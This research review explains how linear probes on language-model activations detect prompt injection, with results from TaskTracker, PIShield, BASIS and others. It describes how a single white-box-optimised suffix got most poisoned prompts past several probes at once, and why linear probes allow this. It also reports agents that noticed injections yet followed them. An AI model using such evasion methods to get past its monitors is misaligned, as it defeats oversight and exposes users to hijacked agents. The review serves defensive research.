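# Linear probes as prompt-injection detectors, and why one adversarial direction can defeat several of them

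## How does a linear probe detect an injected instruction?

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers rather than its text. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the input when the sum passes a threshold. Researchers have used probes to look for properties such as truthfulness and deception. Since 2024, several groups have also trained them to detect prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone other than the user plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. These detectors need little computation and score well on standard tests. Their simplicity also makes them vulnerable, because a change to the text that lowers one probe's score can lower the scores of several others.

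Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise their mail, and one message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The user may never see that instruction. If the assistant follows it, the stranger has used the account without having access to it. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model through a document rather than the chat window. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists cases from real products. A crafted email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. A message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

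The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them all with the same machinery. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Models learn to tell the two apart in training, but only imperfectly.

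### What the probe reads

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The space of these starting vectors is called the input embedding space. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector, so the vector after ten layers is the starting vector plus ten corrections. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and activation space is the space of all such vectors.

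Part of each correction comes from attention, which carries information from one token to another. In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. The model also computes its next word from that token's vector. Most injection probes therefore read the activation at or near the last token. By then the model has processed the stranger's email but has not yet written or done anything, so there is still time to intervene.

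### From activation to alarm

Write h for the activation. The probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and a single constant b. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply each weight by the matching number and add up the products. A second formula turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

For a model whose activations have only three numbers, a probe might have w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The email with the planted line produces h = (1.5, 0.4, 0.8), so its score is s = 3 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 2, which gives p ≈ 0.88. An ordinary email produces h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), so its score is s = 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = −1.2, which gives p ≈ 0.23. At the common threshold of p = 0.5, or s = 0, the probe flags the first email and passes the second. The margin is the distance between a score and the threshold, on the correct side.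 It is 2 for the attack and 1.2 for the harmless email.

The activations that score zero form a flat surface called the decision boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to this surface, so it is also called the normal vector. Moving an activation parallel to the boundary does not change its score. For example, adding (1, 2, 0) to the first activation changes two of its three numbers but leaves s at 2, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

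The weights come from labelled examples. The usual method, logistic regression, gives each attack the label y = 1 and each harmless text y = 0, then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a single example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the probe's weights w is (p − y)h, where p is the predicted probability of an injection, y is the label (1 for an attack) and h is the activation. An attack scored at p = 0.23 contributes −0.77h, so the next training step moves w towards h. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing. Training the probe does not change the language model.

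A detector can err by missing an attack or by flagging something harmless. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so both error rates depend on the threshold. Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. If two attacks score 2.0 and 0.7 and two harmless texts score 0.9 and −1.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

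A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly in practice. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks injected text above clean text, so a threshold that suits one kind of document may be badly wrong for another. Attacks are also rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each real attack caught. Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs (the web pages, files and messages that its tools return) and 1% of them carry an injection, the rate Kale and Vishwanath assume in their cost estimates. A false-alarm rate of 1% then produces 9,900 false alarms and at most 10,000 correct ones.

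An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and words the attack to get past it. The strongest adaptive attackers have white-box access, meaning they know the weights of the model and the probes, so they can compute how any change in wording would change s. Testing the probes on attacks that people wrote without a detector in mind gives little information about how well the probes would detect adaptive attacks.

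### TaskTracker

Later studies often use TaskTracker, a detector from Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA, as a point of comparison. It detects what *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) calls task drift, which is any departure from the user's request caused by outside text. The researchers chose this target over classifying instructions because instructions have no fixed grammar, many legitimate emails contain them, and a planted instruction need not ask for anything harmful. They count even a harmless planted instruction as a security breach if the model follows it, because they hold that data should never act as a command.

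The detector runs the model over the user's request alone and records the activation at the last token. It then does the same for the request together with the outside text. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives the activation delta. A logistic-regression probe, trained separately for each layer, classifies the delta as clean or poisoned.

In both runs, a fixed template surrounds the input and ends in an unfinished sentence that prompts the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model never writes the list. The template is meant to make the pending requests more prominent in the last activation, but it proved unnecessary. On Mistral 7B, probes that Abdelnabi and colleagues trained without it reached AUROCs of at least 0.995 at every layer they tried except the first.

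The subtraction deals with the variety of things users ask for. A request to translate a page and a question about a football match produce different activations for reasons unrelated to any attack, and measuring each case against its own starting point removes part of that difference. Algebraically the score is

s = w·h(after) − w·h(before) + b.

The middle term is constant for any one request, so an attacker who controls only the outside text faces an ordinary linear probe on h(after), with a threshold that varies by request. Abdelnabi and colleagues expected this to make attacks harder, since the attacker may not know the request.

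Each training example paired a paragraph from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, with a user task, which was either one of those questions or a generic job such as translation. Poisoned examples also had an unrelated task at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph, after a lead-in sentence written by GPT-4. There were 418,110 clean examples and the same number of poisoned ones. Jailbreaks (prompts meant to break a model's safety rules) and malicious requests were deliberately left out of the planted training tasks, because the test set consisted largely of such material: harmful questions, jailbreaks and coding tasks, behind lead-ins modelled on known attacks. The test set had 31,134 examples of each class, and in some of them the user also asked for two things at once, which never happened in training.

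The probes coped well with the change. Abdelnabi and colleagues report these AUROCs for two of their six models:

| Layer | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.955 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 31 | 0.996 | 0.972 |

Probes on layer 0 perform poorly in every model, presumably because the last token's activation there contains little information about the earlier text. From layer 7 onwards, probes rank injected inputs above clean ones almost perfectly, but they do not keep improving with depth. In Llama-3 70B, AUROC peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 in the last layers. Using only 5% of the training data was enough for an AUROC of 0.9986.

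According to the paper's appendix, the clean examples in the test set came from HotPotQA, another question-answering collection, while most of the poisoned ones used SQuAD paragraphs, so a probe could in principle gain from telling the two collections apart. A smaller experiment on Phi-3 3.8B is more convincing because both classes used SQuAD paragraphs and contained the same questions. The poisoned version included a sentence telling the model to answer the question, while the clean version worked the question into the prose, with phrasing like "you may be wondering", and then gave the answer. Probes on layers 0 and 7 could barely separate the two versions, scoring 0.618 and 0.577, while those on layers 15, 23 and 31 scored between 0.989 and 0.997. Neither the topic nor the presence of a question can explain the high scores, so the deeper activations carry some information about whether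 a sentence addresses the model as a command.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared a probe on Phi-3 14B with two text classifiers, Meta's open Prompt Guard and Microsoft's proprietary Prompt Shields. On their own test set, the probe scored 0.996, Prompt Shields 0.988 and Prompt Guard 0.974. On an internal collection of about 13,000 harder cases, with long documents, several languages and subtler wording, Prompt Shields scored 0.959, the probe 0.934 and Prompt Guard 0.728. Prompt Shields had been trained on similar data, and the probe reached 0.989 after it was too.

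All of these results come from models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small by the standards of late 2026. They also provide little evidence about adaptive attackers. Two hand-written evasions failed, but neither used the probe's weights. One told the model to lie about its new instructions, and the other presented the planted task as a step in the user's own.

### Reading the document or the conversation

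Later probes kept the linear classifier but changed its input. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the user's request. It runs the outside text alone through a model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by default) and classifies the last token's activation at the layer that performed best on a validation set. The probe detects whether the text contains an instruction, regardless of what the user wanted. It uses no delta because there is no activation from before the text to compare with. Its training set contained 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated samples, from short snippets to 10,000-word passages.

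At a threshold of 0.5, PIShield had an average false-alarm rate of 0.5% over six collections of harmless text and missed 1.4% of attacks over eight collections of poisoned text. Because of its design, the probe may also flag documents that contain instructions for legitimate reasons, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The same design means it can catch a planted instruction that stays close to the user's own task, such as one that dictates a wrong answer to the user's question. Zou and colleagues argue that detectors of task drift may miss such cases.

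The PIShield paper also tested an adaptive attacker with white-box access to the model and the probe, who tried to lower the probe's score while keeping the injection working. On four collections, with 100 samples each, PIShield still caught at least 98% of the attacks. The paper argues that the two goals conflict, because wording that makes a model obey an instruction also makes the instruction easier to detect. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of optimisation, limited to 100 iterations, against one probe, and the attack may have failed because the attacker was weak.

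Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, applied the method to agents, which call tools over many turns. Their probe reads the activation at the start of the agent's next reply, after the whole conversation so far. An example counts as positive if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it. The data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. They trained the probes on attacks in two of these applications. The strictest test used the other two, with attack types and system prompts that were also new.

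Across eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best layer's AUROC on that test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Probes that pointed in random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The best-layer scores are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the same test, as they acknowledge. The best layer varied widely between models. It was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. As few as 256 training examples gave an AUROC of 0.909 on Qwen3-8B. The signal was strongest around the start of the reply and faded once the agent had written its tool call, with the best AUROC in Qwen3-8B dropping from 0.976 to 0.794.

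The two teams disagree about where the signal comes from. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and concluded that this training is critical. Dong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 in the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which also lack instruction tuning. Both findings may hold, because the teams used different models and measures, and Dong and colleagues probed a whole conversation while Zou and colleagues probed a document on its own. Instruction tuning does not seem necessary for every probe of this kind.

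These scores may not carry over to new settings. When Zou and colleagues ran TaskTracker on their own collections, it raised false alarms on no more than 5% of the texts in the four short-document sets, but on 86% and 71% in the two long-document sets, and it missed 32% of attacks on average. PIShield and the Dong probe also scored lower when Gupta and Tembey adapted them to a common prompt format. PIShield's AUROC was 0.793 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.935 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, while the Dong probe's was 0.836 and 0.683. Part of the drop may come from the adaptation, since a method can perform worse when another team adapts it. The original scores may also have been inflated by shortcuts such as text length, which Kale and Vishwanath found in agent probes.

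### Why probes are cheap

A probe does one multiplication per number in the activation, a few thousand in all, while the model performs billions of operations for every token it reads, so most of the computation goes into producing the activation. The Dong probe adds no computation for this step, because the agent has to read the conversation anyway before it can reply. PIShield needs one extra pass over the outside text, which Zou and colleagues measured at 0.033 seconds per sample. TaskTracker with its template took 0.519 seconds. PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether a text is contaminated, took 1.04 seconds, largely because writing an answer is slower than reading. Without the template, TaskTracker could reuse the main model's computation and avoid most of the added time.

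Small text classifiers use even less compute when they run on their own. Prompt Guard took only 0.012 seconds in the same comparison, though it flagged 40% of the harmless texts. The argument for probes is that they use a large model's processing of the text but need roughly as little compute as a small model. But the operator needs access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't normally give out. Dong and colleagues found a partial workaround. When they ran a probe on Qwen3-8B over conversations produced by other models, it did about as well as each of those models' own probes.

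A probe takes little compute, so it works well as a first filter. It screens everything that the agent's tools return, and a slower check, often a second language model that takes about a second per item, examines only what the probe has flagged. Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists probes alongside system prompts, classifiers and changes to training, and warns that these defences will never be fully effective. It also explains that even trusted tools need screening, because a vetted GitHub connector can still load a file that a stranger has poisoned.

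### An instruction present and an instruction obeyed

The labels for all three probes record whether a text contains a planted instruction, not whether the model followed it. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested a non-linear detector based on learned distances, and got similar readings whether the model had carried out the planted task, refused it or ignored it. They considered this an advantage, since detecting drift is easier than predicting whether an injection will succeed.

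Linear probes appear to detect exposure to an injection more easily than they predict whether the attack will succeed. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues trained one probe for each task. The exposure probe reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on various held-out data, and the success probe reached 0.825 to 0.891. *MechAudit-40* (2026), an audit of 40 kinds of attack, reports a wider gap, with 0.993 for exposure and 0.512, close to guessing, for success. Exposure may be easier to detect because it is settled once the model has read the text, while success depends on a later decision.

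A model can fail to defend against an injection even when a probe detects it in the model's activations. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but did not respond to it in its action. In another 30.9%, it never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. The model made an explicit defensive judgement and acted safely in only 22.1%.

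Gupta and Tembey asked which attacks the probes are best at catching. They sorted 2,000 attacks per model by outcome and measured how well each detector separated the failures, and then the successes, from the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The AUROCs for the two later probes were:

| Probe | Model | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.898 | 0.637 |
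| PIShield | Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.812 | 0.873 |
| Dong and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.615 | 0.855 |

PIShield was worse at detecting attacks that succeeded than attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to detect and also easy for the model to refuse, while a subtler one produces a weaker signal and influences the reply more. The Dong probe, which reads the model's internal state just before the reply, was better at detecting successful attacks, even though its training labels also marked only whether an injection was present. The successful and failed attacks differed in wording, length and type, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

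To decide how to respond to an alarm, an operator needs to know whether the model will follow an injection as well as whether one is present. An email that contains an injection usually also contains something the user wants summarised, so blocking it is a loss if the model would have ignored the injection. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two linear probes trained on the model's attention, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether the model will follow it, and blocks an input only when both fire. Gupta and Tembey report that the presence probe detected injections perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, while the probe trained for that purpose averaged 0.953.

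That last figure is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result in *MechAudit-40*, perhaps because the two evaluations hold different things fixed. *MechAudit-40* scored predictions of success separately for each pairing of model and attack. Pooling its data raised the AUROC to 0.656, but only because attacks succeed more often in some pairings than in others. Qin and colleagues varied how strongly the developer's instructions resisted injection, and their probe may have scored well partly by recognising the stronger prompts. If so, it predicts how vulnerable a set-up is better than it predicts whether a particular attack will succeed.

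Tests of evasion also need to distinguish a low probe score from a successful attack. Text that evades the probe does harm only if the model still follows the planted instruction.

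## Can one added text defeat several probes at once?

A defender can run several probes at different layers, in the hope that one will catch text that another misses. Rahman and Alouani (2026) tested this on TaskTracker in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*. One piece of added text got 93.91% of poisoned prompts past all five probes on one model, and 99.63% on another.

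The attacker can plant an instruction in the text that the model retrieves and append a suffix, but cannot change the user's request, the model or the probes. With white-box access, the researchers optimised one suffix against all five probes together. The suffix is universal: the same string goes on every document. They fitted it on prompts from TaskTracker's training set and scored it on the 31,134 poisoned prompts in the test set. Because the two sets contain different kinds of planted task, the suffix had to work on injections unlike those used to make it.

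### Scores with and without the suffix

The probes read layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31 of Phi-3 3.8B and Llama-3 8B. Without a suffix, they classified these shares of the test prompts correctly:

| Model and text | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, clean | 71.56% | 97.39% | 78.45% | 80.45% | 93.06% |
| Phi-3, poisoned | 57.31% | 98.54% | 99.46% | 99.91% | 99.37% |
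| Llama-3, clean | 66.99% | 92.83% | 92.54% | 94.89% | 91.29% |
| Llama-3, poisoned | 64.79% | 83.53% | 96.67% | 97.94% | 94.59% |

The layer-0 probes were poor, as expected. The others caught most attacks, although Llama-3's layer-7 probe missed 16.47% of them. The paper's text gives error rates below 6% for all the later Llama-3 probes, but its table contradicts this. On Phi-3, the probes at layers 15 and 23 flagged about a fifth of the clean prompts, even though probes at those layers had AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.998 in the original TaskTracker tests. A high AUROC means that a probe ranks attacks above clean text almost perfectly, but its threshold can still be set too low, so that it flags many clean prompts.

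Before anyone attacked the probes, 99.74% of the poisoned prompts were flagged by at least three of the five Phi-3 probes, and only 0.17%, or about 53 prompts, got past all five Llama-3 probes. If the Llama-3 probes made their mistakes independently, their separate miss rates would predict fewer than one such prompt, so these probes already tended to miss some of the same prompts.

With the suffix attached, Rahman and Alouani counted how many poisoned prompts the probes classified as clean:

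| Probes fooled | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 93.91% | 99.63% |
| The last four | 95.28% | 99.63% |
| A majority (at least three) | 99.79% | 99.99% |

On Llama-3, only about 115 of the 31,134 prompts still set off any probe. Leaving out the weak layer-0 probe barely changes the figures.

The rows of the table correspond to different ways of combining the probes. The attacker has to fool every probe if one alarm is enough to block a text, but only three of the five if the probes decide by majority vote. Blocking on any alarm is harder to evade, but it also blocks a harmless text whenever a single probe raises a false alarm. On Phi-3, only 67.77% of the clean prompts passed all of the last four probes, so a system that blocked on any alarm from those four would block the other 32%. It would still catch less than 5% of the attacks that carried the suffix. A majority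 vote of all five probes would block about 6% of the clean prompts and catch 0.21% of those attacks.

Other suffixes also defeated the probes. For an experiment on retraining the probes, the researchers made more suffixes for Phi-3 and held back ten for testing. When these ten were tested against the original probes, a majority of the probes was correct on between 0.11% and 1.60% of the poisoned prompts, depending on the suffix.

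The result also weakens one argument for activation deltas. Abdelnabi and colleagues expected TaskTracker to be harder to evade for an attacker who didn't know the user's request. But a fixed suffix works across thousands of requests, which suggests that not knowing the request does little to stop an attacker who has the weights.

### Does the model still follow the injection?

Under the paper's threat model, an adaptive attack succeeds only if the text evades the probes and the planted instruction still works. The rates above measure only evasion. The optimisation also targeted only the probes' verdicts and did nothing to keep the injection effective.

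To check the second condition, Rahman and Alouani ran both models on several test prompts, with and without a suffix, and compared the replies. They call this analysis preliminary. Without a suffix, both models always answered the user's harmless requests and sometimes answered the planted ones. With the suffix, Llama-3 behaved much the same, but Phi-3 usually ignored the user's request and wrote about words in the suffix.

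In one example, the user asked which organisation had arranged the founding of a school, and the planted line asked for code that squares a number. Without the suffix, Phi-3 named the organisation and wrote a short Python function. With it, Phi-3 ignored the user's question, began discussing a MySQL database and wrote a squaring function in SQL. The paper describes this as ignoring both instructions, although the SQL function does roughly what the planted line asked for. Such replies can be hard to score, and the paper gives no rate for attacks that both evaded the probes and worked.

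The researchers argue that the suffix still helps the attacker, because derailing the user's request is itself a form of manipulation. This is true for an attacker who wants to spoil an answer or make an assistant unusable, but not for one who wants an invoice forwarded, because the model must then carry out a specific action correctly.

For Llama-3, the missing rate depends almost entirely on q, the share of prompts with the suffix attached in which the model follows the planted instruction. Only 0.37% of those prompts set off any probe, so the share that both works and evades the probes lies between q − 0.37 percentage points and q. The probes therefore provide almost no protection against this suffix. For Phi-3 the range is wider, at 6.09 points, and the replies suggest that the suffix itself changes q a great deal.

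Added text can also make attacks less likely to succeed. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised a universal suffix for Qwen3-4B on 20 attacks and added it to 280 others. The model complied with 10% of those 280, compared with 28% without the suffix.

### Tests on newer models

Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B are small models from 2024, and all the probes came from one method. Rahman and Alouani also fitted the suffix to every probe they later tested it on, so their results don't show whether it would fool a probe the attacker had never seen, such as one a defender keeps secret.

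Evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond TaskTracker. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that attackers can evade many kinds of activation monitor while the model still produces the unwanted behaviour. For injection probes on newer models, the closest tests come from papers that propose or study a detector, and none repeats the five-probe experiment. Kale and Vishwanath did not study adaptive attacks.

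Wen and colleagues tested a single linear probe at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. The model played a customer-service agent for a fictional company, and the attacks were instructions to drop that role. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught every ordinary attack. Detection fell to 47.5% when the attacks included a suffix optimised with white-box access to lower the probe's score and keep the model compliant. The researchers report that the model still complied but don't give a rate. The attacks arrived in the user's message rather than in a retrieved document, so the test only partly represents indirect injection.

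The drop is large, but much smaller than on Phi-3 and Llama-3, even though the attacker had to evade only one probe. The same suffix barely affected a separate text classifier, which caught 62.5% of the attacks without the suffix and 60.0% with it.

Qin and colleagues measured how often an attack both worked and got past their defence, BASIS. BASIS blocks an input only when both of its probes fire, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. On Qwen3-8B, with a sentiment-classification task, they tried two optimisation methods against each probe, with 50 attacks for each pairing of method and probe. One method succeeded against the probe that predicts obedience, with 12 of the 50 attacks (24%) both working and getting past BASIS, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. The share of successful injections that BASIS caught fell from 94.0% to 73.3%.

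In the other three combinations, the attackers got the model to follow the injection in at least 98% of cases, compared with 10% for ordinary attacks, but none of the working attacks got past the defence. The samples are small, and zero successes in 50 tries is still compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

The main evidence to the contrary is that PIShield almost completely resisted its white-box attacker. Zou and colleagues gave that attacker a harder task than the TaskTracker test did, because the optimised text had to make the model follow the planted instruction as well as evade the probe. They also had the attacker rewrite the instruction itself rather than append a universal suffix. But the paper reports only how many attacks the probe missed, not how many of the rewritten instructions the model followed, so it is unclear whether the attacks worked but were detected or failed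 at both goals.

The gap between PIShield's miss rate of 0–2% and the 99.63% on Llama-3 has several possible explanations. Zou and colleagues suggest that evading the probe conflicts with controlling the model. If so, the TaskTracker suffix may have succeeded so widely because its makers didn't require the injection to work. PIShield's attacker may also have been weaker, or its probe may be more robust than TaskTracker's. No experiment has separated these explanations. Repeating the five-probe test while also requiring the injection to work would be a good start.

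### Attacks written by people

A public competition tested TaskTracker against people who knew how it worked and wrote their own attacks. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants wrote emails to trick a simulated assistant into sending a message. They knew which defence they faced and could try as often as they liked. The organisers pointed them to papers about the defences and, where applicable, to the classifiers' checkpoints, but withheld the assistant's system prompt and the exact name of its email tool. A submission counted only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence missed it and the assistant called the email tool with the right contents.

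On the last of the four levels, teams also had to get the assistant to leak a profit forecast from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 44% of the teams that tried this level against TaskTracker eventually succeeded. Across the competition, successful teams averaged 159 failed submissions against TaskTracker before their first success on a level. People can therefore defeat the detector and still get the injected task done.

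The competition also offers some support for the idea that the two goals conflict. In the first phase, about 19% of the submissions that the defences detected triggered the email tool (34,000 of 183,000), compared with 4% of those that went undetected (7,200 of 180,000). However, these figures pool all the defences, and many undetected emails may have been weak drafts that neither looked like attacks nor worked. The difference could therefore arise even if a skilled attacker had no trouble achieving both goals.

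Afterwards, the organisers replayed 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the tool. TaskTracker caught 76.1% of them when it ran on Phi-3 14B, 88.1% on Phi-4 and 94.9% on Phi-3.5 MoE. The newer models may give better signals, but participants had also written these attacks against an older version of the detector. In the second phase, TaskTracker ran on newer models from the start. The Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 versions caught 99.1% and 99.8% of that phase's 3,688 attacks, though several other defences had also changed.

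The replay gives a rough idea of how often attacks that evade one probe also evade a probe on another model. The Phi-3 version missed 23.9% of the first-phase attacks. The Phi-4 version caught about 70% of those, so together the two caught 92.7% of all the attacks. They still missed the same attacks more often than chance would predict, since Phi-4 missed 12% of all the attacks but 31% of those that Phi-3 had missed. An attacker with the weights of both models could optimise against both probes, and no test has measured how much the second probe would help in that case.

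## Why does the same shift fool a linear probe on almost every input?

The suffixes that defeated TaskTracker worked on thousands of documents and requests that played no part in making them. Part of the explanation lies in the probe's own arithmetic. Suppose that some added text changes the activation from h to h + d. The new score is

s(h + d) = w·(h + d) + b = s(h) + w·d.

The change in score, w·d, does not depend on the activation h, so a given d moves every email's score by the same amount. With the weights used earlier, w = (2, −1, 0.5), the shift d = (−1, 1, 0) lowers every score by 3. The score of the email with the planted line falls from 2 to −1, so the probe misses it, and the ordinary email's score falls from −1.2 to −4.2. TaskTracker's scores also move by w·d, because the activation it subtracts does not depend on the outside text.

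If a shift lowers every score by D, the probe misses every attack whose original score was less than D above the detection threshold.

Suppose a probe's weight vector has length 1, so that a score is also a distance from the decision boundary. Suppose also that attack scores follow a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for harmless texts follow the same curve centered on −4.

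| Drop in score | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 84.1% |
| 6 | 97.7% |

Without a shift, this probe has an AUROC of nearly 1, but that does not protect it against a shift that lowers its scores by 6. Tightly clustered attack scores normally indicate a good probe. Here they also mean that the attacks fall below the threshold at nearly the same shift size.

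Lowering the threshold helps only a little. After the shift lowers attack scores by 6, attacks average −2 and harmless texts average −4, so the AUROC is still about 0.92. A new threshold of −2 would catch half the attacks and flag 2.3% of harmless texts. An attacker who knew about the new threshold could again hide 97.7% of attacks by lowering their scores by 8 instead of 6.

### Aligned and random shifts

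The size of the drop depends on both the direction and the length of the shift. If w has length 1, then w·d equals the length of d times the cosine of the angle between w and d. A shift of length 10 directly against w lowers the score by 10, the largest drop possible for a shift of that length.

A shift of length 10 in a random direction barely changes the score. Only the part of the shift along w affects the score, and a random shift spreads its length over all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3 8B's activations. The part along w therefore typically has a length of 10/√4096, or about 0.16, and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. A random shift would typically need a length of 6 × √4096 = 384 to move the score by 6.

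Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general version of this comparison in *Robustness of classifiers*. To change the verdict of a linear classifier in n dimensions, a shift in a random direction must be roughly √n times as long as the best possible shift. If the attacker can choose the best shift within m randomly selected dimensions, the factor falls to about √(n/m), which is 10 when the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions. An attacker with only partial influence over the activations can therefore change the verdict with a much shorter shift than a random one would need to be.

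The argument comes from image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to explain why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier fail. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of neural networks, or overfitting. In a linear model, many small changes can add up when each has the right sign. Suppose a probe has 4,096 weights, each either 1/64 or −1/64. Changing every number in the activation by 0.1, always in the direction that reduces the score, lowers it by 4,096 × 0.1/64 = 6.4.

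"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as most injection probes, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The paper also points out that random noise with a mean of zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so a probe that passes a test with random noise may still fail against a chosen shift.

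### The flat-boundary theorem

In the digit experiment, the 3s needed a push in one direction and the 7s in the other, but a universal shift must be the same for every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reported such shifts for deep image classifiers. Adding one fixed pattern, about 4% as long as a typical image vector, changed the CaffeNet network's label for 85% of images, while a random pattern of the same length changed it for 10%.

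To find the cause, the researchers compared the normal vectors of the decision boundary near different images. A deep network's boundary bends, so these vectors can point in many directions, but most of them lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. Adding a random pattern from a 100-dimensional subspace that captured the main directions changed the labels of 38% of the images. The researchers noted that for a two-class linear classifier, all the normal vectors lie along one line.

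Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this observation into a theorem. For each input x, let r(x) be the shortest change that takes x to the boundary. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary, and the theorem sets its length to 1 for every input to keep the formulas simple. It then makes two assumptions:

- Some subspace with m dimensions contains nearly all of each r(x). More exactly, the part of r(x) inside the subspace has length at least 1 − ξ for almost every input.
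- The boundary is flat enough near each input. If a vector v has length at most ρ and reaches at least as far as r(x) in the direction of r(x) or its opposite, then adding v or subtracting it changes the label.

Under these assumptions, there is a single vector v, of length at most ρ = √(e·m)/(δ(1 − ξ)), such that for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs x, either x + v or x − v gets a different label from x. Here e ≈ 2.718, and δ is the largest share of inputs that may keep their label under both shifts.

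The proof uses a random vector v of length ρ in the subspace. For any one input, the chance that v fails to fool the probe is at most δ. On average, v therefore fails on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, so at least one v fails on no more than that fraction.

The required length grows with √m, where m is the number of dimensions the normals span, rather than with √n as it does for random noise. For a linear probe, m = 1 and ξ = 0, and the guarantee is loose. It says that a vector at most 33 times as long as the distance to the boundary will fool 95% of inputs, but a vector along the normal that is only as long as that distance already reaches the boundary from every input. The theorem is more useful for classifiers whose normals point in several directions.

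Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call v a universal direction if either x + v or x − v fools the classifier for almost every input x. The choice of sign matters because one fixed vector can fool a linear classifier on only half the inputs when its two classes are equally common. A shift that pushes attacks across the boundary pushes harmless texts further into their own side. This limit does not protect a detector, because the attacker only wants attacks to pass as harmless, and a single vector can make them all do so.

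The flat model did not fully explain why deep image networks fail, and the 2017 paper went on to attribute much of their weakness to curved boundaries. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that deep image networks are unusually non-linear in adversarial directions, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. The formula for a linear probe is still exact in activation space, but these objections affect the step from text to activation, which a deep network performs.

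### Which shifts can text produce?

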